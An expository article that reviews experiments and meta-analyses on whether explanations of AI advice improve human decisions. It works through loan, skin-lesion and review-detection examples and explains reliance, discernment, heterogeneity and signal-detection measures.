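# Why explanations of AI advice sometimes improve human decisions and sometimes do not

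## AI advice, explanations and the conflicting findings

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer on a particular case, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the final decision. Clinicians use such systems to identify skin conditions from photographs, and researchers have also studied AI-advised decisions in lending, pretrial detention and the detection of fake hotel reviews. Many systems also display an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave its advice. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

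Designers add explanations to AI advice partly for transparency and accountability, and partly because they expect the explanations to help people make better decisions. But adding an explanation to the same advice has raised the accuracy of people's decisions in some experiments, lowered it in others, and made no difference in still others.

Explanations have other uses, such as helping developers find faults in a model. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022), which surveys the experiments and proposes a theory of them, leaves those uses aside because an explanation that doesn't help much with a single case may still be good for debugging. Measuring only the accuracy of decisions can also miss effects that people care about. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played loan officers and overrode the AI's profit-maximising advice more often when an explanation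 revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Scoring decisions by repayment alone would not show this as an improvement.

### The standard experiment

Suppose a bakery owner asks to borrow $10,000 from a bank. Her file shows a yearly income of $52,000, some credit-card debt, eight years in business and two missed payments in the past year. The following experiment uses cases like hers.

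1. The participant, in the role of loan officer, sees the file.
2. The AI's recommendation appears: reject.
3. In one group, an explanation appears with it. Another group, the advice-only condition, sees the recommendation and nothing more.
4. The participant approves or rejects the loan.
5. The experimenter scores the decision against the correct answer, here whether the borrower repaid.

Each participant works through perhaps ten or twelve cases, and the experimenter compares the groups' average scores. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a loan experiment of this kind. Participants first learned in a training phase that the AI could be wrong. They then judged twelve loan applications. The AI was right on eight, wrongly recommended a loan on two and wrongly recommended a rejection on two.

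Experimenters usually select cases so that the AI has a chosen accuracy, the same for every group. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave university students ten abstract visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They did not alter the AI's answers. One of the two models that supplied the advice gets 87.9% right on the standard test set for these puzzles, so the students saw far more wrong advice than an ordinary user of that model would. Without this selection there would be too few errors to study, but the results describe behaviour at an error rate the experimenters chose.

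Studies also differ in when participants see the AI's advice and explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had some participants judge a skin image before seeing the AI's diagnosis and showed others the diagnosis from the start. In a smaller study with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues revealed the material in stages and let students revise their answers at each stage. Accuracy rose from 37.0% before any help to 49.8% after the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation.

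### Four accuracies

A complete experiment yields four accuracies: the person alone, the AI alone, people with the advice only, and people with the advice and an explanation. Cohen and colleagues had all four in the ten-puzzle study. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the AI, by construction, 60%. The groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether or not they also saw an explanation, and the differences among those groups were too small to tell from chance. (With 20 students in each group, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.)

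In the study by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's answer with an explanation were more than twice as accurate as students who worked alone, but students who saw only the answer improved just as much. The effect of an explanation can be isolated only by comparing people who receive advice with people who receive the same advice plus an explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, statistically pools earlier experiments and therefore separates comparisons with unaided people from comparisons with people who received advice alone.

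Even when an explanation helps, much of the improvement can come from the rest of the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Compared with unaided judgments, accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points when people saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and by 4.8 points when they saw the prediction with only the AI's confidence in it. The explanation therefore accounts for about three points, less than half of the gain.

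"Advice only" can also mean different things. The comparison group in that study saw how confident the AI was, whereas the one in Cohen and colleagues' study saw only an answer. A confidence figure already gives people some basis for deciding when to follow the AI, so an explanation may add less.

### Kinds of explanation

The AI has recommended that the bank reject the bakery owner. Four kinds of explanation might accompany that advice.

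A *feature attribution* marks the parts of the input that most affected the AI's output. Here it could be a bar chart showing that the two missed payments pushed strongly towards rejection, the card debt pushed slightly the same way, and the eight years in business pushed towards approval. For text, the equivalent is a set of highlighted words, and for a picture, it is a heat map. Cohen and colleagues made their heat maps by blanking out one small square of the picture at a time and recording how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. They gave the strongest colour to the squares that changed the score most.

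An *example-based explanation* presents similar cases, such as three earlier applicants with much the same income and debts who all defaulted. Its effect depends a good deal on how the software picks the cases. In the skin study, the software retrieved similar images with the same label as the AI's prediction, so the examples supported the AI's diagnosis even when it was wrong.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the bakery owner, the explanation might be that the AI would have recommended approval if there had been no missed payments.

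A *written rationale* gives the reasons in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. It might read: "The applicant's income is steady, but two missed payments within a year, on top of existing card debt, suggest trouble with cash flow."

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led the AI to its output. None of the four kinds is automatically faithful. Many feature attributions are approximations that a separate method computes afterward, and a rationale can be even further removed from the AI's process. In the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a different model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for it. The kinds also differ in how they can help someone judge the loan. The bar chart and the counterfactual describe how the AI responds to the file, while the earlier borrowers are evidence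 about lending itself, and a rationale may contain some of that evidence too.

### Reliance, discernment and complementary performance

If the bakery owner would repay the loan, the advice to reject her is wrong, and an officer who follows it shows *overreliance*, the acceptance of wrong advice. If she would default, the advice is correct, and an officer who approves the loan anyway shows *underreliance*, the rejection of correct advice. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that both terms assume a right answer. They do not fit judgment calls on which experts could defend more than one choice.

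An officer can avoid rejecting correct advice by accepting everything, or avoid accepting wrong advice by rejecting everything, but either way commits the other error more often. The better goal is *discernment*, which is how much more often a person accepts correct advice than wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 applications. If the officer accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations (90%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%), discernment is 40 percentage points. An officer who accepts everything has a discernment of zero.

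This officer gets 82 of the 100 cases right, 72 by accepting correct advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice. The AI alone would have got 80. If the officer alone would have got 70, the two together have reached *complementary performance*, meaning they are more accurate than either would be alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls this "synergy". Lay people in the skin study did not reach it. They were right on 69.7% of the images alone and 75.8% with the AI, but the AI alone was right on 83.3%. Some individuals do outscore the AI, as did 24 of the 80 participants who saw only its predictions in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

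The arithmetic is this simple only because a loan decision has two options, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The visual puzzles had eight options, so a student could rightly reject the AI's advice and still choose a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted an error as recovered only if the student also found the correct solution.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in ordinary language raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A direct test found no reliable difference between the effect of explanations on acceptance of correct advice and their effect on acceptance of wrong advice. The results could therefore reflect a slight general increase in agreement with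 the AI, and the paper cautions against interpreting them as better discernment.

### Why researchers expected explanations to help

The original hope was that explanations would help people recognize bad advice by revealing the bad reasons behind it. If the bar chart shows that the AI recommends rejecting the bakery owner mainly because of her postcode, or if the rationale mentions an unpaid loan that appears nowhere in her file, the officer has grounds to overrule it. A sound reason should also persuade an officer who was about to ignore correct advice to follow it.

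Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) wrote that explainable systems should instil enough trust for people to use the AI's correct recommendations, but not so much that they miss its errors. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, likewise describe explanations as a means to avoid both "uncritical acceptance and unwarranted dismissal". *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* explains that written rationales could do this by letting people judge whether the argument holds, when they could otherwise check only whether the advice matches a prior hunch.

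An explanation can help a loan officer catch wrong advice only if the reasons given for it are visibly worse than those given for correct advice, and a language model may well write an equally smooth paragraph for either. The officer then has to read the reasons, know enough about lending to notice the flaw, and act on it. Fok and Weld treat exposing an odd reason as the best case for a feature attribution. They argue that people tend to take an attribution that fits their intuitions as confirmation, and often find it convenient to explain away one that does not.

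### Results in both directions

Fok and Weld found studies with conflicting results. In some, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone and better than people given advice without explanations, but never better than the AI, which was much more accurate than the participants. Blindly trusting the AI would produce the same improvement. Many other studies found no improvement, and a handful found complementary performance, where people and the AI together do better than either alone.

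Newer experiments with written rationales have also produced conflicting results. On questions from the Law School Admission Test, Cohen and colleagues found 48.5% accuracy with advice only and 72.5% with a rationale from a language model. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen innovation proposals. They found that rationales made evaluators comply with the AI more but did not improve the quality of their decisions compared with unexplained advice.

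The two experiments differ in the task, the participants and the AI, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. An explanation might affect a decision in at least six ways, and several may be at work at once. It may simply change how often people agree with the AI, which helps when the advice is correct and hurts when it is wrong. It may give the officer useful information that the officer lacked, such as how similar borrowers fared. It may make the advice easier to check, for example by pointing to the one entry in the file that settles the question. But reading an explanation also takes mental effort, which may leave the officer with less for the file itself. A fluent explanation may also persuade the officer by sounding competent, whether or not the advice is good. Finally, the effect may depend on what the officer already knows about lending and about the AI's usual mistakes.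 For example, an experienced officer may see at once that two missed payments mean little for a seasonal business, while a novice may take them as a good reason to refuse.

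## What the pooled studies show

A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Experiments on AI advice use different tasks and scoring, so the analyst first converts their results to a common scale, usually the *standardized mean difference*. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers who see only the AI's recommendation get 70% of cases right, officers who also see an explanation get 73%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standardized mean difference is 3/15, or 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

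### The average gain from an explanation

The most direct evidence comes from Haag, who pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, participants classified cases, and each answer was either right or wrong. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learned while seeing explanations could carry over to cases without explanations.

People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.28 to 0.76. They did better than people who received AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If scores vary as much as in the loan example, 0.52 means about eight more correct decisions in every hundred, and 0.09 means one or two.

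An earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that explained advice improved performance, but detected no effect of explanations when the comparison group also received the AI's predictions. It covered only nine articles. According to Haag, its estimate of the added effect was similarly small and probably missed statistical significance because of that small number. Tripling the number of articles therefore changed the precision of the estimate more than its size. The two analyses share some articles, so the later one extends the earlier one rather than independently confirming it.

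### How much the studies disagree

An average effect of 0.09 could come from ten experiments that each have a true effect of 0.09, or from five with a gain of 0.50 and five with a loss of 0.32. Explanations barely matter in the first case but matter a great deal in the second. A designer needs to know which case applies, and that requires looking at how widely the results vary.

In an experiment with 50 people in each group, chance differences between the groups typically shift the measured effect by about 0.2 in either direction. If the true effect were 0.09 everywhere, about a third of experiments of that size would still find that people did worse with explanations. Published results in both directions are therefore not enough to show that explanations help in some settings and hurt in others.

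*Heterogeneity* is variation beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, analysts take each result's distance from the pooled average, divide it by that result's sampling error, square it, and add up the squares. The total is called Q. If every comparison had the same true effect, Q would be close to k − 1, where k is the number of comparisons. Haag had 68 comparisons of explained advice with advice alone, so chance would give a Q of about 67. The actual value was 133.48. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

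I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = (133.48 − 67) / 133.48 ≈ 50%

About half of the variation between these results is thus more than chance explains. For explained advice against no help, I² was 86%.

Haag's summaries of individual studies include both gains and losses. In three experiments, people judging whether mushrooms were edible did better with explanations than with advice alone. In an investment game, feature attributions changed how participants weighed borrowers' characteristics and sometimes led them to rely on wrong predictions, which lowered their performance.

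Five of the 68 comparisons lay unusually far from the average. When Haag removed them, I² fell to 15% and the average was nearly unchanged at 0.10. Haag concluded that a few study conditions cause most of the disagreement.

This conclusion needs some care, because removing the most extreme results reduces the variation in any collection. About three of 68 results would exceed Haag's cut-off by chance alone, but these five were too extreme to be due to chance. Removing them lowered Q by 60, or about 12 per comparison, while a comparison that differs only by chance adds about one. Something in those experiments probably made explanations unusually helpful or harmful. Haag suggests that their contexts differed but does not say how.

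The true effects in the other 63 comparisons may still differ considerably, even with an I² of 15%. I² is the share of variation that comes from real differences rather than chance, so it can be low simply because the experiments are small and chance variation is large. A rough calculation from Haag's intervals, treating all comparisons as equally precise, gives the true effects a standard deviation of about 0.2 in the full set and 0.1 without the five. Most true effects would then lie between about −0.35 and 0.5 in the full set, and between −0.1 and 0.3 in the reduced one. Large losses look rare, but small losses and gains of three times the average are still possible.

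I² also misses gains and losses that cancel within a single experiment, because that experiment enters the meta-analysis as a zero.

### Risk of bias

Haag also used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's *risk of bias*, the risk that flaws in its design, conduct or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were failing to explain how people were assigned to groups and excluding participants after assignment. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

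The measured benefit of adding an explanation rose with the studies' risk of bias, from 0.05 in low-risk studies to 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Differences this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the data no longer rule out an effect of zero.

This pattern suggests that weaker methods exaggerate the benefit, and Haag takes it as a sign that the true effect is probably smaller than 0.09. But only four studies were high-risk, and they may also differ from the others in task or participants. The comparison with unaided people shows no such pattern. The effect was 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns, a difference that chance could explain.

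Poor methods do not seem to account for the disagreement between studies either. I² was still 53% after Haag removed the high-risk ones.

### Type of explanation

Feature attributions improved performance over advice alone by 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.19). The estimated effect was 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) for example-based explanations and −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) for counterfactuals. A direct test found no significant difference between the three types, and the intervals for the last two are wide enough to include 0.11, so these results do not show that only feature attributions work.

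Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The intervals support only a weaker claim, that the existing studies are too few and too varied to rank the types. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task, so the same type could help with one task and hinder with another. That would also produce similar averages for all three types.

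Haag could not test several other factors that might matter more, including the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanation, and users' trust and knowledge of AI, because most studies did not report the relevant measures or the measures varied too little. The advice-only groups also differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence along with its prediction.

### Comparisons with the better of person and AI

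Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested whether people and AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. They found 74 papers that reported 106 experiments, and calculated 370 effect sizes from them. (There are more effect sizes than experiments because one experiment can have several conditions or measures of performance.)

People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (effect size −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results for the second comparison varied widely between studies (I² = 97.7%). Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

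Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is weaker evidence than Haag's about the effect of explanations. It compared results with and without explanations, and many of these came from different experiments with different tasks, participants and AI systems. An explanation could have helped in its own experiment without the benefit showing up in such a comparison.

They nevertheless suggested that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry" and study other factors. That goes further than their result allows, because when effects vary this much, the lack of an average difference does not show that explanations rarely matter. They also said that the effect of an explanation might depend on the type of AI, but that there were too few studies to detect this.

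It did matter whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The overall average of −0.23 combines these opposite results. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments that used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People alone correctly judged 55% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, and with the AI they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

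A reanalysis of the same 74 papers suggests that the average for explanations may hide a similar split. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included conditions with this feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The researchers found no clear sign that feedback mattered in conditions without explanations.

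Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because a loan officer who finds out which borrowers repaid can learn which of the AI's reasons to take seriously. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes, against 148 for explanations without it. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The −0.31 compares people who saw explained advice with the better of person and AI, not with people who saw the same advice unexplained, so it does not mean that explanations lowered accuracy.

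### Generative AI and written rationales

Most of this evidence predates the wide use of language models. Haag pooled only studies of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published up to June 2023, most of which did not use generative AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI. Its AI agents search for experiments, read the papers, extract the numbers and update the meta-analysis as new work appears. By October 2026 it had drawn 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The general pattern therefore also holds for generative AI.

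The result for explanations did change in the newer studies, where people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its advice (p = 0.002, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference). Perhaps a language model's written explanation gives people more usable information than a bar chart or heat map does. But the experiments with explanations may also have had better advice or more suitable tasks, and the analysis cannot separate these influences. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

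*AutoAnalysis* also uses unaided people as its baseline, so it does not isolate the effect of adding a written rationale to the same advice. Evidence on that effect still comes from individual experiments, such as the conflicting ones on law-school questions and innovation proposals.

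## How agreement with the AI turns into accuracy

Two experiments can find opposite effects of explanations even if their participants react to them in the same way. If explanations make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, people's accuracy will tend to rise where most of the advice is correct and fall where much of it is wrong. The AI's accuracy, which experimenters usually set when they select the cases, is one of the factors that Haag's meta-analysis could not test.

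### The accuracy identity

Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right. A person's accuracy is then:

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

This is true of any task, since the AI is either right or wrong on each case. In a decision with two options, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice both give the right answer. The effect of adding an explanation is therefore:

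change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of correct advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Suppose loan officers who see only the AI's recommendation accept 70% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice. An explanation raises these rates to 80% and 52%. The result depends on the AI they are working with:

| AI's accuracy | Officers with advice only | Officers with an explanation | Change |
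|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.0% | 73.6% | +5.6 points |
| 50% | 65.0% | 64.0% | −1.0 point |
| 30% | 63.0% | 57.6% | −5.4 points |

The officers respond to the explanation the same way in every row. The gain and the loss cancel when 10p = 12(1 − p), so the break-even accuracy is 12/22, or about 55%. One experimenter could report that explanations help and another that they harm, even if their experiments differed only in how many of the AI's errors they included.

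The table assumes that acceptance rates stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy. People who notice that an AI is often wrong will probably accept less of its advice, so real results may vary less neatly with p.

The break-even point also depends on the number of options. When there are more than two, someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose a wrong answer, so accepting wrong advice reduces accuracy by less. If the officers would otherwise have found the right answer in only half of the cases where the explanation led them to accept wrong advice, the 12-point rise would lower their accuracy on cases with wrong advice by six points. The break-even accuracy would then be 6/16, or about 38%.

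### Sensitivity and threshold

In the loan example, discernment falls from 30 points (70 − 40) to 28 (80 − 52). The drop could reflect a slightly weaker ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, or a greater willingness to accept advice in general. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures this ability and willingness separately.

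The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the officer with an impression of how sound it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong advice looks sounder than some correct advice. The officer accepts whatever exceeds a certain threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that correct and wrong advice make, measured in standard deviations. To estimate it, researchers convert each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve, written z, and subtract:

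d′ = z(acceptance of correct advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

Without the explanation, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.253), or 0.78. With the explanation, it is 0.842 − 0.050, or 0.79. Sensitivity is almost unchanged, but the threshold has dropped by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the officers accept advice that they would previously have found slightly too doubtful.

Discernment, measured as the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, shrinks when people accept nearly everything, even if their ability to judge advice stays the same. Officers with a d′ of 0.78 who accepted 95% of correct advice would also accept about 81% of wrong advice, a difference of only 14 points. Researchers who report only this difference can therefore mistake a change of threshold for a change of ability. However, d′ assumes that impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and two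 acceptance rates are not enough to test that.

A lower threshold for accepting advice can improve accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the best threshold for officers with this sensitivity would have them accept about 98% of correct advice and 92% of wrong advice. They would be right on 80.5% of cases, 12 points better than they did with advice alone and half a point better than the AI by itself. An explanation could produce this whole gain by lowering the threshold, without helping officers recognise errors.

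### Quantity and quality of reliance

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) analyze how reliance on AI advice affects accuracy in experiments with two-option decisions. They distinguish the *quantity* of reliance, which is the share of all advice that a person accepts, from its *quality*, which is how well the person chooses which advice to accept.

They imagine an AI that is right on 70 of 100 cases and a person who accepts half of its advice at random, and so gets 50 cases right. One explanation leads the person to accept only 30 recommendations, all of them correct. The person then gets 60 cases right, 30 by accepting correct advice and 30 by rejecting all the wrong advice. Another explanation leads the person to accept 90 recommendations and reject ten correct ones. The person again gets 60 right, but has accepted every one of the AI's errors.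 An experiment that reported only accuracy would make the two explanations look equally good.

If a person accepts a share A of the advice and cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice at all, the expected accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

Each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.4 points of accuracy when the AI is right 70% of the time, and 0.8 points when it is right 90% of the time. Experimenters can use this line as a benchmark, since only accuracy above it is evidence that people are telling good advice from bad.

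The framework also implies that complementary performance is possible only if a person accepts enough of the AI's advice. The person gets more cases right than the AI only if they reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, a person who rejects 20 recommendations can at best reject the ten wrong ones and ten correct ones, which leaves them with 90 correct, the same as the AI. Anyone who accepts less than 80% of this AI's advice must do worse than the AI alone. In general, a person can beat an AI with accuracy p only by accepting more than a 2p − 1 share of its advice.

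A person can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its recommendations at random, the person has an 18.3% chance of outscoring it. Many experiments give each participant only ten or twenty cases, so some participants will seem to complement the AI even though they can't tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

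Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance by calculating the lowest and highest accuracy a person could reach at a given level of acceptance, then scoring where the person's actual accuracy falls between them, from 0 to 1. They recommend this score for comparing studies because, they argue, the AI's accuracy does not influence it. But if the AI is right a share p of the time, a person who accepts more than that share of its advice, choosing at random, has an expected score of 1 − p under their formula. That is 0.33 when the AI is right 67% of the time and 0.43 when it is right 57% of the time. They report scores of 0.22 to 0.29 in an experiment where the AI was right about 67% of the time and 0.50 to 0.53 in one where it was right 57% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the difference in the AIs' accuracy.

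The latter, their own earlier experiment, also shows that explanations do not always increase agreement. Participants accepted 59.6% of the advice without explanations, 61.0% when a feature attribution highlighted only task-relevant features, and 56.5% when it highlighted gendered features. Accuracy was slightly lower with either explanation. The AI's accuracy was so close to chance that the quantity of reliance made almost no difference, since a three-point change in acceptance moves expected accuracy by less than half a point.

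A person who accepts all of the AI's advice is exactly as accurate as the AI. An explanation that made a person accept a random selection of the advice they had been rejecting would therefore move their accuracy towards the AI's, which would help people who were doing worse than the AI and hurt those who were doing better. Lowering a person's threshold for accepting advice does somewhat better than this, because they accept the most plausible of the advice they had been rejecting. Two early and influential experiments differ in whether people were doing worse or better than the AI.

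### When the AI is far better than people

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by paid online workers. The AI, a simple classifier that weighed the words in each review, was right on 87% of the reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, also paid online workers, who saw three training examples and then judged 20 reviews each, with a bonus for every correct answer.

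One explanation was a heat map that shaded the ten most influential words in blue, with darker shades for more influential words. It did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Another showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
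| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heat map | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heat map added 10.6 points to the accuracy of people who saw the AI's answer, a far larger gain than the average in the meta-analyses. But one sentence about the AI's accuracy, which gave no information about any particular review, raised accuracy at least as much. All of these groups were still well below the AI's accuracy of 87%.

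Participants who saw the heat map accepted 78.7% of the AI's answers. If they had accepted that share at random, their accuracy would have been 71.2% by the formula for people with no discernment, only 1.3 points below their actual accuracy. The figures imply they accepted about 79% of the correct answers and 74% of the wrong ones. Nearly all of their advantage over people who saw the answer alone could therefore have come from agreeing with the AI more often.

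Lai and Tan also tested heat maps that highlighted words at random, and these too raised acceptance, to 73.4%. They falsely told other participants that the classifier was about 50% accurate, no better than chance. This group still did better than participants who received no accuracy figure, apparently because any figure made them follow the AI more. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the AI was correct "5 out of 10 times".

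The real heat maps raised acceptance significantly more than the random ones, and people who saw highlighted words without the AI's answer did slightly better than people who saw only the review. One participant had noticed in the training examples that fakes often used "my" and "I". So some people learned something about fake reviews from the highlighting, but it gave little help in spotting the classifier's mistakes.

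### When people are as good as the AI

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier results, including this one, in which explanations improved people's accuracy but the AI would have done better alone. In one task, guessing people's income category, participants scored 65% without help and 73% with it, while the AI scored 75%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered four-option logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot tests scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the law-school questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

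About 100 people took part in each condition. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions, and learned after each one whether they had been right. For the review tasks, the largest bonuses required accuracy above 90%, so participants could not earn them by copying the AI.

The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words in the reviews or, for the law-school questions, an argument of at most two sentences. The researchers wrote these arguments with the help of a test-preparation book, because no automatic method at the time produced reasonable ones.

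Every group that received advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results further. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, as could the corresponding differences on the other two tasks.

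On beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy did not show the change in behaviour. The estimate of the decrease is less precise than the overall result because each participant saw only eight wrong recommendations in the beer task and seven in the law-school task.

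The AI's accuracy was nearly the same on hotel reviews (87%) and beer reviews (84%), so p alone cannot explain why the results differed. The experiments also differed in how often the advice people rejected was correct. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answer scored 25 points below the AI, which means they rejected 25 more correct answers than wrong ones in every 100 cases. Almost anything that made them agree with the AI more often would help them. In the beer experiment, participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored five points above the AI, so they rejected more wrong answers than correct ones. An explanation would help them only if it changed their minds selectively.

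People's own skill therefore matters as well as the AI's accuracy. Someone who can judge beer reviews already accepts most of the correct advice and rejects much of the wrong advice, so reversing their rejections would rarely help. When the AI is 84% accurate, accepting one percentage point more of the correct advice offsets accepting five points more of the wrong advice, but a person who already accepts nearly all the correct advice has little room for even that one point.

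The two experiments also differ in other ways. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to every group that received advice and told participants the correct answers during the task. Lai and Tan did neither in their comparison of the heat map with the answer alone. Either difference could have left explanations with less to add in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The arithmetic shows how the gap in skill could produce the contrast, but confirming that it did would take an experiment that varies only this gap.

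Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce overreliance. Their "adaptive" explanations gave evidence only for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for both answers when its confidence was low. People agreed less with the low-confidence advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was less confident, so rejecting more of that advice helps only if people can pick out the seven errors.

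### A cue with no information

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tests more directly whether people can gain accuracy from a cue that is unrelated to whether the advice is correct. In the experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking price of each of 16 cars was reasonable or too high. A language model gave them advice based on photographs and written specifications, and it was right on 75% of the cars.

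Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. These agreed for half of the cars. Agreement was no evidence that the final advice was correct, because the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

Participants nevertheless treated it as evidence. When the assessments of a car agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People therefore caught fewer errors, but their overall accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made no difference.

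The same calculation applies to this experiment's written explanations, which raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.7 points, while participants overrode wrong advice 2.3 points less often. The net gain is 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, and it comes entirely from cases where the advice was correct. The d′ estimated from the underlying rates rises slightly, from 0.27 to 0.35, but the paper's caution against reading the gain as better discernment still applies.

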